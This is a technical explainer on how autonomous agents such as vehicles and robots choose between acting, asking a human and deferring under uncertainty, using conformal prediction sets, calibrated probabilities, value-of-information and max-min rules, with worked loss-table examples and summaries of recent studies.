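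With only two possible labels, the runner-up's probability is always one minus the top label's, so set size can't reverse the order of the inputs. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) show that a set rule with one cut-off is then Chow's rule with a different threshold. They compared several rules on software that checks passport photographs against 14 criteria, such as open eyes and no sunglasses. For each criterion, the software passes the photograph, flags a violation or requests a retake.

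| Rule | Compliant criteria wrongly flagged | Violations wrongly passed | Decisions sent to a retake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide | 4.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Chow's rule | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Sets, one cut-off for both classes | 3.5% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Sets, separate cut-off for each class | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Adaptive prediction sets, randomised | 2.6% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Chow's rule did better than sets with a separate cut-off for each class, which wrongly passed just as many violations and raised more false alarms. The randomised adaptive sets did about as well as Chow's rule with fewer retakes, so the test doesn't show that probabilities are better than sets in general. Only the sets with separate cut-offs guarantee coverage of the violations. The photographs were synthetic and almost all had exactly one violation, which made the classifiers' task easier than it would be at a passport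 office.

Gangrade and colleagues measured what share of images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, each method could label while keeping mistakes to about 1% of all images. A plain cut-off on the network's confidence labelled 67.2%, more than two networks designed to abstain (64.5% and 63.5%). It labelled fewer than the researchers' own method, which learns a region of confident predictions for each class and labelled 74.0%.

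### What an answer is worth

The vehicle can also use the expected-loss rule to decide whether to ask an operator what the object is. If the operator always identified the object correctly, the vehicle would keep its speed for a bag (loss 0), slow down for an animal (4) and stop for a pedestrian (6). Its expected loss with the operator's help would be 0.80 × 0 + 0.19 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.82, compared with 3.36 for its best action without an answer. A perfect answer would therefore reduce the expected loss by 2.54.

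If the combined loss from the operator's time and the delay is more than 2.54, the vehicle should slow down without asking. This limit does not depend on α, but under the rule based on set size, α determines whether the vehicle asks or acts. The operator's answer has no value when the set is {dog, deer}.

The same calculation can rank narrower questions.

| Question, answered correctly | Expected loss after the answer | Value of the answer |
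|---|---|---|
| What is it? | 0.82 | 2.54 |
| Is it a bag? | 1.20 | 2.16 |
| Is it a pedestrian? | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| Is it an animal? | 3.36 | 0 |

Asking whether the object is an animal is useless, even though "animal" is in the set, because the vehicle slows down whatever the answer. If the answer is no, the object is probably a bag, but the remaining chance of a pedestrian still makes slowing down the best choice. Asking whether it is a pedestrian is more useful, even though the set excludes that label.

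*Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a policy for agents that talk with people. The agent subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each possible question, then asks the best one if the result is positive and acts if it isn't. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant using this kind of reasoning satisfied users' preferences in household planning 13–15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, with a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the assistant often did better by acting first.

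Real answers can be wrong or unhelpful, which lowers the value of asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) analyzes whether a simulated robot that has failed at a task should ask a human about the cause or attempt a repair. The loss is 1 for the right repair, 11 for a wrong repair followed by the right one, and 3 for a question. The simulated human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15%, and names a wrong cause 5%.

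Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is correct. Acting on that diagnosis has an expected loss of p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p. Asking has an expected loss of 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p, where the 0.15 term covers unhelpful replies, after which the robot acts on its own diagnosis. The robot should therefore ask when p is below about 0.59 and act when it is above. At p = 0.4, asking has the lower expected loss (5.4 against 7.0), and at p = 0.8, acting does (3.0 against 4.8). If the loss from asking a question were 1 instead of 3, the robot should ask whenever p is below about 0.82. If it were 10, the robot should never ask.

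### Deferring according to how good the human is

The human in that calculation is equally reliable on every problem. Learned deferral drops this assumption by training a second model, the rejector, to decide who handles each input. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out the basic version, in which the system loses 1 for every wrong answer, whether the classifier or the human gave it. The best rule is then to hand an input to the human whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's top label.

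Suppose a vehicle's top label for an object has a probability of 0.80 both in daylight and at night. If a remote operator identifies 95% of similar objects correctly in daylight but only 70% in grainy night images, the vehicle should defer by day and decide for itself at night. Chow's rule would treat the two images alike because it uses a single refusal cost. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) cites earlier work showing that deferring on the classifier's confidence alone is suboptimal, and gives a more general loss in which the cost of deferring can vary with the input and the expert.

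The training data must include the human's answers as well as the true labels, and the rejector can become outdated if the human's skill changes. The basic version also counts all mistakes equally. At night it would leave the decision to the vehicle because 0.80 is more than 0.70, although misclassifying a pedestrian is far worse than misclassifying a bag. To account for this, the designers would have to compare expected losses instead of the chances of being right.

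### The decision-theoretic case against sets

Hullman and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who wants the lowest expected loss, and knows the correct probability of each label given the available evidence, needs no other information about the object. Different users can also apply their own loss tables to the same probabilities, so a heavy lorry and a small delivery robot could share a classifier but react differently to the same object.

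No single procedure for choosing an action from a set of labels is best for minimizing expected loss. Hullman and colleagues list several strategies people might follow, and two of them lead the vehicle to different actions. If it divides the probability equally between bag and animal, the expected losses are 20 for keeping speed, 3 for slowing down and 6 for stopping, so it slows down. If it wrongly treats 90% coverage as a 10% chance that the object is outside this particular set, it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.10. Slowing down then has an expected loss above 10, so it stops.

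A set also cannot improve on correct probabilities. Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who already knows how inputs and labels are related learns nothing new from the set.

Their paper is about human decision-makers, who may round a high probability up to certainty. A robot's planning software doesn't do this, so the argument for probabilities is stronger for robots. But Hullman and colleagues also warn that even calibrated probabilities can mislead a decision-maker who has relevant information that the model lacks. A vehicle is in this position if its radar readings don't reach its image classifier, and it would have to combine those readings with the classifier's probabilities before choosing an action.

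*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best way to use sets when a decision-maker knows only the coverage and wants to guard against the worst distribution consistent with it. According to the same paper, though, an agent that has calibrated probabilities and cares about expected results should act on those probabilities. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an agent can get calibrated probabilities.

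### When the probabilities are wrong

A small error in a probability can change the best action. If the classifier assigns 0.01 to "pedestrian" but 4% of such objects are pedestrians (and correspondingly fewer are bags), slowing down has an expected loss of 6.3 and the vehicle should stop. Stopping becomes the better action when the share of pedestrians exceeds about 3.7%.

Neural networks often make larger errors than this, in either direction. Older image classifiers were typically overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current ones tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of data and close to calibrated, or slightly overconfident, when conditions change. *CALIBER* (2026) presents a training method that improved language models' calibration on two sets of questions unlike the training data, but errors remained.

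In Pathak and Krishna's tests, the stated confidence of six open vision-language models didn't predict whether their diagnoses were correct. Changing the cost of a question fourfold also didn't affect how often the models asked for help. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on the model's measured accuracy for each type of failure. This method doesn't rely on the model's confidence, but it assigns the same p to every failure of a given type.

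Even a simple confidence threshold needs scores that rank inputs roughly correctly. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold can lower accuracy unless the predictions it removes are, on average, no more accurate than those that remain. In a test on film ratings whose patterns shifted over time, confidence based on the number of past ratings violated this condition as often as random refusals did. Conformal sets built from badly ordered scores would also be a poor guide to when to ask.

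Designers can correct miscalibration with held-out labelled examples. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, study how much this helps when there are two classes and two actions. They split the avoidable loss into two parts. Recalibration removes the part caused by miscalibration, which arises only when the error moves a probability across the threshold between the two actions. The other part remains because a calibrated forecast is correct only on average over the inputs that receive it, and those inputs can have different true probabilities.

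Suppose that 90% of the objects for which the vehicle's forecast is 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 appear in daylight, and 0.2% of those are pedestrians. The other 10% appear at night, and 8.2% of those are pedestrians. The average is 1%, which matches the forecast, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The vehicle slows down for all of these objects. At night, slowing down has an expected loss of about 10.4, while stopping would have a loss of 6. Coverage is also an average, so it can hide the same kind of difference. Designers need a better model or a separate calibration for day and night to fix this.

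### What calibration would have to achieve

Full calibration requires the forecast to match the actual frequencies for every combination of probabilities the classifier can output. The amount of data this requires grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, according to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025). Full calibration is therefore impractical for a classifier with many labels.

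Kiyani and colleagues prove that a much weaker condition, decision calibration, is sufficient for a worst-case guarantee. It requires one test per action. Among all the objects for which the vehicle would slow down, the average forecast for each label must equal that label's actual frequency, and the same must hold for keeping speed and for stopping. If the forecasts pass, no other rule that uses only the forecasts has a better worst-case expected result than acting on them, where the worst case is over all distributions consistent with the tests.

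The daylight and night example can pass these tests because the vehicle slows down for every object and the average forecast is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out a better policy that also uses the time of day.

Severe but rare mistakes are the hardest to check. Suppose an object can only be a bag or a pedestrian. With the vehicle's loss table, keeping speed is better than slowing down only if the chance of a pedestrian is below about 0.22%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the designers would need about 1,350 labelled objects for which the vehicle would keep speed, with no pedestrians among them. They would need more objects if the stakes were higher. In tests, choosing by expected loss gave a low average loss but more critical mistakes than the worst-case rule.

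A set with 90% coverage doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee allows a pedestrian miss rate far above 0.22%. Acting on probabilities is the better policy only if the loss table is roughly right and the forecasts pass the test for each action, under the conditions the agent will meet and with enough data to detect the rare errors that matter most.

If the forecasts meet only a weaker condition, Kiyani and colleagues calculate the most harmful frequencies still consistent with it and choose the best action for those. They tested this on a staffing decision based on bicycle rental forecasts. The cautious rule scored 0.463 under normal conditions, against 0.474 for trusting the forecast (higher is better). Under the conditions most damaging to trusting the forecast, the cautious rule scored 0.412, against 0.393.

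## Choose the action with the least bad worst case

An agent doesn't need to know which label is true if the same action is right for every label in its set. As with {dog, deer}, a vehicle with the set {pedestrian, cyclist} has no reason to ask, because it should stop for either.

The set {bag, animal} is harder because its labels call for different actions. One way to decide is to find each action's worst loss over the labels in the set and choose the action whose worst loss is smallest.

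| Action | Bag | Animal | Worst loss in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Slow down | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under this rule, the vehicle slows down. The rule is called max-min because, in the version with utilities, the agent maximizes its minimum utility. If one action is best for every label in the set, no other action has a smaller worst loss, so the rule needs no special case for {pedestrian, cyclist}.

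The max-min rule needs the loss table but not the probabilities. Because stopping has a fixed loss of 6, the rule never chooses an action whose worst-case loss is higher than 6. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, Simeone (2026) points out that the available actions can include safe actions such as stopping, and also abstention, in which the agent hands the decision to a human or a larger model.

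If asking an operator is one of the actions, the value of the answer can be very different under the max-min rule and the expected-loss rule. Under the max-min rule, the vehicle shouldn't ask, because even with a correct answer the worst loss is still 4 (for an animal), plus the loss from asking. Under the expected-loss rule, the answer was worth 2.54, mostly because the object is probably a bag and the vehicle could then avoid slowing down, a benefit the max-min rule doesn't count.

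### From coverage to a limit on the loss

If the object is a bag or an animal, slowing down has a loss of at most 4. Each set gives a limit of this kind for the action the vehicle chooses, and the loss can exceed the limit only if the set misses the true label. With C(X) as the set and Y as the true label,

P(loss ≤ limit) ≥ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, the loss therefore stays within its limit for at least 90% of objects on average. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) notes that any decision rule has such a limit. Keeping speed, for example, would have a limit of 40. The max-min rule gives the lowest limit that the set allows.

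In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues asked when an agent should want such limits. Their agent assigns each input an action and a utility level. It wants the average level to be as high as possible, provided that the utility it gets reaches the assigned level with probability at least 1 − α. In terms of losses, it wants the lowest average limit that holds with that probability. Financial risk managers call the corresponding quantity value at risk. The agent's objective doesn't depend on how far a loss exceeds the limit.

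Kiyani and colleagues proved that, for α below 0.5, no policy has a better worst-case result than max-min if the agent knows only its sets and their coverage. The worst case is over all distributions consistent with that coverage. Intuitively, coverage doesn't reveal how often each label in a set is true. All the objects with the set {bag, animal} might be animals, so a vehicle can guarantee a loss of at most 4 if it slows down, but only at most 40 if it keeps its speed.

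They also proved that an agent with this aim can do as well with well-designed sets as with the full distribution. The proof starts with the best possible policy, which may use the full distribution. For each object, the set consists of all the labels for which the policy's action stays within its limit. This set contains the true label exactly when the limit holds, so it has the required coverage, and applying max-min to it gives a limit at least as good.

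### Sets designed for the decision

Adding a label to a set can raise an action's worst loss but never lower it, so large sets make the max-min rule cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) found this with language models that write a tutor's reply. The labels were teaching strategies, and the sets were large because the right strategy was often unclear. Strategies with low rewards, such as giving a generic answer, were in more than half of the sets. The max-min rule therefore picked replies that suited those strategies, which can make the results worse. The rule did better on a review-writing task, where the sets were smaller.

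The choice of labels in a set matters as well as their number. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, build sets of related labels. In their example, the standard method returns nine diagnoses for a photograph of a squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Some are benign and some are malignant, and they call for completely different treatment. Their method returns five diagnoses from one malignant family. Both methods target 90% coverage.

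The designer assigns a loss to each possible set, such as the number of disease families it spans. One version of the method adds labels from most to least probable, as adaptive prediction sets do, but each label's score includes a penalty for the loss assigned to the set up to that point. Another version uses the loss to choose the order in which it adds labels. Calibration then sets the threshold as usual, so coverage doesn't depend on the choice of loss. In some tests, the average loss fell by 60–75%.

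A coherent set can still be long. On a cleaned dataset of skin photographs with 49 possible conditions, the version that reorders the labels returned ten or more labels for 677 images, compared with 588 for the standard method and 383 for the penalized version. The losses also apply to the set, not to the action that follows, so a clinician or robot still needs a rule for choosing an action.

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), designs the sets and chooses the actions together. It uses the classifier's probabilities to calculate the loss that each level of coverage would bring for a given object. For the vehicle's object, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, there are three useful options.

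| Coverage for this object | Best action | Limit on the loss | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Keep speed | 0 | {bag} |
| 99% | Slow down | 4 | {bag, animal} |
| 100% | Stop | 6 | {bag, animal, pedestrian} |

To choose among them, RAC in effect adds a penalty, β, multiplied by the chance that the set misses the true label. The totals are 0.2β for keeping speed, 4 + 0.01β for slowing down and 6 for stopping. The vehicle keeps its speed if β is below about 21, slows down if β is between 21 and 200, and stops if β is above 200. RAC uses the same β for every object and adjusts it on the calibration examples until the sets reach the required coverage. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but the limits are then higher than necessary.

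This procedure gives more coverage to objects for which extra coverage makes the worst case only slightly worse, so the misses are concentrated among objects for which it would make the worst case much worse. With β = 20, the vehicle would keep its speed towards this object despite an estimated 20% chance that it isn't a bag. RAC allows this as long as the sets for other objects bring average coverage up to 1 − α.

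### Labels outside the set

The most serious objection to the max-min rule is that it ignores labels outside the set. With the set {bag, animal}, the vehicle slows down whether the loss from hitting a pedestrian at reduced speed is 100 or a million. With {bag} alone, it keeps its speed, as it would under the top-label rule. The rule limits the worst-case loss only for the 95% of objects whose true label is in the set, and the other 5% may include fatal accidents.

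*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, by Tao Wang and Edgar Dobriban, replaces the limit with the expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage. For a given action, let "in" be its worst loss over labels inside the set and "out" its worst loss over labels outside. Let q be the probability that the true label is inside, which must be at least 1 − α. The largest possible expected loss is then

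q × in + (1 − q) × out.

This is a straight line in q, so its highest point is at one end of the range from 1 − α to 1. If out is no larger than in, the worst case is q = 1, which gives in. If out is larger, the worst case is q = 1 − α, which gives (1 − α) × in + α × out. Both cases fit one formula:

score = in + α × max(out − in, 0).

The agent picks the action with the lowest score. With α = 0, this is the max-min rule.

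Suppose the vehicle's designers have collected enough calibration examples to get the set {bag, animal} at α = 0.05.

| Action | Worst loss inside | Loss for a pedestrian | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 40 | 1000 | 40 + 0.05 × 960 = 88 |
| Slow down | 4 | 100 | 4 + 0.05 × 96 = 8.8 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The vehicle now stops. It would slow down, as under the max-min rule, only if α were below about 0.021.

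At α = 0.05, this protection makes the vehicle stop for every object, whatever set the classifier returns, so the classifier has no effect on what the vehicle does. Even if the set is {bag} alone, and the object is almost certainly a bag, the scores are 50 for keeping speed, 6.9 for slowing down and 6 for stopping, so the vehicle stops. With {bag}, it slows down only if α is below about 0.041, and keeps its speed only if α is below about 0.0022. To build a set that leaves out any label at α = 0.0022, the designers would need about 450 calibration objects, and many more if the classifier did badly on some of them.

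The 0.0022 matches the 0.22% limit for keeping speed under the expected-loss rule, because the formula allows for every missed label being a pedestrian. The classifier gave the vehicle's object a 0.01 probability of being a pedestrian, a fifth of α. Wang and Dobriban suggest guarantees for individual labels as an extension, which could keep the formula from assigning all of α to the worst label.

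Neither rule works when the set is empty. The max-min rule has no labels to compare, and the formula has no distribution to use, because no distribution can assign 95% of its probability to an empty set. A vehicle needs a separate instruction for that case.

### The chest X-ray tests

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays with four labels and four possible actions. Wang and Dobriban then tested their own method, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), on the same task. ROCP builds sets suited to the formula above and then applies the formula to them. Both teams compared their methods with "best response", the expected-loss rule applied to calibrated probabilities.

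The table gives the losses, converted from a utility table that Kiyani and colleagues drew up with AI assistance. The figures in brackets are from a second version, in which Wang and Dobriban made the severe mistakes ten times as bad.

| True label | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 (100) | 0 | 7 (70) | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 (100) | 7 (70) | 0 | 2 |
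| Lung opacity | 9 (90) | 6 (60) | 6 (60) | 0 |

In Kiyani and colleagues' test with the original losses, best response had the best average result, but it chose no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC, at α = 0.02, did so for under 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. The trade-off was similar in their test on film recommendations, where RAC, at α = 0.05, recommended 75% fewer films that the user would have rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but its average utility was 15% lower.

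The X-ray result depends as much on the classifier as on the decision rule. With these losses, taking no action is better than ordering more tests only if the probability of "normal" is above roughly 54% to 60%, depending on the alternative diagnosis. The classifier must therefore have assigned "normal" a probability above one half for most of the patients with COVID-19. Best response relied on those forecasts, while RAC's larger sets protected it from them.

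The evaluation also can't show whether max-min improves on simply counting labels. In this loss table, "more tests" has the smallest worst-case loss for every set with two or more labels. Max-min therefore selects treatment when the set has one label and more tests otherwise, just as a label-counting robot acts when there is one label and asks otherwise. The task has no set like {pedestrian, cyclist}, where the same action suits both labels.

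Wang and Dobriban measured the average loss and the rate of critical mistakes, meaning the share of patients with a given serious condition who got the worst possible action for it. They averaged both over 20 random splits of the data.

| Losses | Average loss | Critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Best response lowest, RAC next, ROCP slightly higher | ROCP fewest, RAC more, best response many more |
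| Severe mistakes ten times as bad | ROCP close to best response, RAC much worse at larger α | ROCP almost none, RAC about as many as before |

With the original losses, the penalty for labels outside the set is small, and the two rules gave nearly identical results when applied to the same standard conformal sets. The difference in the second row is large because RAC's choices for single-label sets don't depend on losses outside the set.

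With the tenfold losses and α above 0.06, however, ROCP orders tests for every patient, whatever the X-ray looks like, because "more tests" has the lowest score for every possible set. Even for {normal}, "no action" scores 100α, which is more than 6. ROCP's record is near-perfect at these larger values of α because ordering tests is never the worst action for any label.

The tenfold losses also weaken the case against best response. If leaving a patient with COVID-19 untreated is a catastrophe, a loss of 10 is too low, and a designer who relies on expected loss should raise it. With a loss of 100, best response chooses "no action" over "more tests" only if the probability of "normal" is above about 94% (when COVID-19 is the alternative). This makes it far more careful, and its average loss was still slightly lower than ROCP's. Some of its critical mistakes in the original test therefore happened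 because the loss table set the losses for them too low. The rest came from poor forecasts, and a better loss table only partly protects against those.

### The driving test

Wang and Dobriban's other experiment used BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Each image gets one of eight labels, which record whether the way ahead is blocked, whether a vehicle is close on the left, and whether one is close on the right. They derived the true labels from the position and size of the objects that human annotators had marked. They then took confidence scores from an off-the-shelf object detector, YOLO11, and converted them to calibrated probabilities for each of the three conditions.

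| Action | Way ahead clear | Way ahead blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 60 |
| Turn left or right | 5 (65 if a vehicle is there) | 3 (63 if a vehicle is there) |
| Stop | 6 | 2 |

Suppose the set leaves open whether the way ahead is blocked but rules out a vehicle on the left. The worst-case losses are then 60 for keeping going, 5 for turning left and 6 for stopping. Under the max-min rule, the car turns left because its worst-case loss is one point lower than for stopping, even though the loss is 65 if the set wrongly rules out a vehicle there. Under the formula, turning left scores 5 + 60α, so the car stops when α exceeds about 0.017.

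The results fit this pattern. RAC's average loss began to rise once α passed about 0.03, and beyond that point the formula also gave lower losses than max-min when both used the same standard sets. No other method, including best response, had a lower average loss than ROCP at any value of α. ROCP also made fewer critical mistakes (actions that cause a collision) than RAC. In their summary of the experiments, Wang and Dobriban report that it made fewer than best response too.

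ROCP did better in this experiment than it would for the invented vehicle, because a collision here is only ten times as bad as an unnecessary stop. If the set contains only labels for which the way ahead is clear, ROCP selects "keep going" for any α below 0.1. In the invented loss table, hitting a pedestrian at full speed is about 167 times as bad as stopping, so the same formula makes that vehicle stop. Wang and Dobriban call the experiment a toy. It uses single images and leaves out speeds and what other road users do next.

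### Average coverage and coverage for each action

The theory behind the formula assumes that coverage is at least 1 − α for every input, but conformal sets guarantee this only on average. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and rely on their experiments to show that the rule still helps.

The gap can change which action is best. Suppose the vehicle's set is {bag, animal} for every object and α is 0.02. Slowing down then scores 5.92, below the 6 for stopping, so the vehicle slows down. But if 10% of the objects appear at night and all the misses occur at night, the sets miss 20% of the nighttime objects. The expected loss from slowing down at night could then be as high as 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 23.2.

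The max-min guarantee has a similar weakness. If a vehicle keeps its speed for 20% of objects and α is 0.05, all the misses could fall among that 20%. The limit would then fail for a quarter of those objects, even though it holds for 95% of objects overall.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, address this by requiring coverage of 1 − α separately for each action the agent takes. This guarantee is stronger than average coverage, and designers can achieve it with a finite sample, which they cannot do for coverage for every input. Their algorithm gives each action its own version of the penalty β. Changing one penalty changes the sets, which changes the agent's actions and therefore which objects count towards each guarantee, so the algorithm has to adjust all the penalties together.

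On the chest X-rays, with α = 0.05, Zhu and colleagues' method was the only one that reached the target for every action. It made far fewer critical errors than RAC, but its limits on the loss were slightly higher. Its sets had 3.37 labels on average and RAC's had 3.25, both high when there are only four labels. With the losses above, sets as large as RAC's would lead to more tests for at least three quarters of patients. Zhu and colleagues' method chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while RAC, best response and the other set-based methods never chose it.

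### Actions that change the outcome

The vehicle's action doesn't change whether an object on the road is a bag or an animal, but in other decisions the uncertain outcome depends on the action. If the vehicle sounds its horn, an animal may run off the road or into its path, so sounding the horn and staying silent need separate sets of possible outcomes. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, extend the max-min rule to such cases. The agent gets a set for each action and chooses the action whose set has the least bad worst outcome.

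Even if each of these sets has 90% coverage, the sets for the actions the agent chooses may have less. A set that wrongly omits a bad outcome makes its action look safer than it is, so the agent is more likely to choose that action. If two actions' sets each miss the outcome 10% of the time, on different occasions, the agent could choose the action with the faulty set whenever there is one, which would reduce coverage to 80%. Zheng and Jin instead require coverage for the outcome of the action the agent chooses, and prove that max-min is then the best worst-case policy for an agent that wants high utility with probability 1 − α.

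Their method divides past records of inputs, actions and outcomes into three parts.

1. The first part trains a model that predicts the outcome of each action.
2. The second part determines which action the agent will choose for each input. The method then fixes this policy.
3. The third part calibrates the sets. It uses only records in which the past action matches the fixed policy, and gives more weight to those in which that action was unlikely.

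In a simulation with three actions and four outcomes, this method reached its coverage targets. RAC, which predicted the outcome without regard to the action, fell slightly short of its targets.

Zheng and Jin also used records from a marketing experiment in which a retailer randomly chose which of 64,000 customers to email. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. The researchers set the following utilities, where higher is better.

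| Action | No visit | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If a single set contains both outcomes, max-min sends no email, because the worst-case utility is 0.25 without an email and 0.10 with one. With separate sets for the two actions, the average guaranteed utility was higher than RAC's at every α from 0.02 to 0.20. At small α, this was because fewer of the customers who got no email had a set with both outcomes, so their guaranteed utility was more often 0.40 instead of 0.25. At larger α, the method sent more emails than RAC, and nearly all the customers who got one had the set {visit}, with a guaranteed utility of 0.90.

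Those figures are the worst-case utilities over the labels in each set, not the utilities that the customers' behaviour produced. At α = 0.20, the actual utility can be lower than the worst-case utility for a fifth of customers, and the guarantee still holds if all of them got an email and never visited. Each of them would have a worst-case utility of 0.90 and an actual utility of 0.10.

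## Look again before deciding

The vehicle can use several images before choosing an action. At 60 metres the object on the road may fill only a few dozen pixels, so a bag and a dog can look alike. At 20 metres it fills about nine times as many, and the set {bag, animal} may have shrunk to {animal}. A set with several labels often shrinks as the object comes nearer or the light changes.

Adding a second sensor can also shrink the set. Garcia-Ceja (2024), in *Multi-View Conformal Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion*, tested this on a program that recognizes seven household activities, such as mopping and typing. At α = 0.05, 82% of the sets held more than one label when the program used only sound, and 44% did when it used only a wrist motion sensor. A model trained on both sensors reduced this to 15%, with coverage still at about 95%.

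A simpler method builds one set per sensor and keeps the labels that appear in both. This left 20% of the sets with more than one label. The guaranteed coverage drops from 95% to 90%, because the true label is lost if either set misses it, but coverage in the test was still 94%.

### Waiting for the same label several times in a row

In *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) replaced the alarm in their earlier monitor with a loop that requests another image.

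1. The camera takes a frame, and the classifier returns a prediction set.
2. If the set is empty or has several labels, the system takes another frame.
3. If the set is a singleton, the system checks whether the previous frame gave the same one.
4. Once the same singleton has appeared in k consecutive frames, the vehicle acts on it. Any interruption restarts the count.

They tested the loop on a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes and 30-frame videos, each filmed as a car approached a sign. They set α to 0.017, chosen the same way as for the monitor. On individual frames drawn at random, the sets missed the true label 1.7% of the time, as intended. On complete videos, the sets missed it in 5.6% of frames. Most mistakes came early in the videos, when the sign was still small and blurred.

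As k rose, the error rate fell at most settings of α, but the average number of frames before a decision increased. With α below 0.003, the loop never reached a decision, so a vehicle with that setting would need a separate instruction for what to do when it can no longer wait. Each frame took about a millisecond to process, so computing time was not the obstacle.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos attribute the jump from 1.7% to 5.6% to the dependence between frames, but the way they divided the data suggests another cause. They drew the individual test frames at random from videos whose other frames went into training and calibration, so the network had already trained on nearly identical pictures of most of these signs. The complete videos showed signs that were not in the training data. Calibrating on videos held out of training would probably have closed much of the gap.

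### Why consecutive frames repeat the same mistake

Dependence between frames limits what the k-consecutive rule can achieve. If the classifier had an independent 5.6% chance of error on each frame, it would get three given frames all wrong about once in 5,700 times. But suppose that 5% of signs have a sticker that makes the classifier name the same wrong sign in every frame, and that errors on other signs are rare and scattered. The error rate per frame can still be 5.6%, but the rule will accept a wrong label for at least 5% of signs, however large k is.

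The rule therefore works best against mistakes that change from frame to frame, such as those due to motion blur. It also helps because it makes the vehicle wait until the sign looks larger. Ignoring the first ten frames and deciding on the eleventh might give the same improvement.

Processing each frame separately doesn't make the frames independent. If a robot mislabels a sofa in one picture, it will usually make the same mistake in another taken a second later, whether or not it remembers the first. In *CommCP*, however, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's judgements are independent over time because it uses only its current view. Their system has household robots send one another calibrated messages about objects they have seen. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Segmentation for Human-to-Robot Assembly Teleoperation* (2026) is more cautious, reporting measured coverage for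 its video frames without claiming a guarantee.

Some ways of combining images allow for dependence. In *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025) study apps whose users upload several photographs of one plant. Averaging the classifier's probabilities over the photographs and applying a threshold calibrated on single photographs breaks exchangeability. Their method instead calculates a p-value for each label and photograph, with a low value counting against the label. The p-value is roughly the share of the label's calibration examples that fit the label no better than the photograph does.

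The most tolerant rule they list, the Bonferroni rule, divides α by the number of images. With α = 0.1 and five photographs, it drops a label only if at least one photograph gives that label a p-value below 0.02. The photographs may depend on one another in any way, as long as each one resembles the calibration photographs. For 30 video frames the limit would be about 0.0033, and a label needs at least 300 calibration examples to get a p-value below that.

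### Exploring until one answer is left

Designers can also calibrate on whole sequences. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) built a robot that answers multiple-choice questions about a home, such as whether the dishwasher is open, by driving around and looking. At each stop, a vision-language model gives every answer a probability, and the robot uses these probabilities to build a prediction set. It keeps only the answers that have appeared in every set so far, and stops when one is left.

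With ordinary calibration, this would soon eliminate the right answer. If ten sets each missed it 10% of the time, independently, all ten would contain it only 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore ran the robot through about 300 calibration tasks and set the cut-off using the lowest score the right answer received at any step of each task. With α = 0.1, the right answer stays above the cut-off at every step in at least 90% of new tasks, so the robot can stop at any step without weakening this guarantee.

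This approach needs exchangeability only between tasks, so the frames within a task can be arbitrarily similar. However, the calibration tasks must use the same exploration policy that the robot will use later. A robot that spends more time in corridors sees more uninformative views, so its lowest scores will be different.

The model often answers confidently even when it sees only a blank wall, so the score gives uninformative views less weight. An answer's score is its probability minus one, multiplied by the view's estimated relevance. Suppose the model gives answer B a probability of 0.02, and answers scoring below −0.5 are dropped from the set (invented figures). If the relevance is 0.05, as for a wall, B scores 0.05 × (0.02 − 1) = −0.049 and stays. If the relevance is 0.9, as for a clear view of the dishwasher, B scores −0.882 and is dropped.

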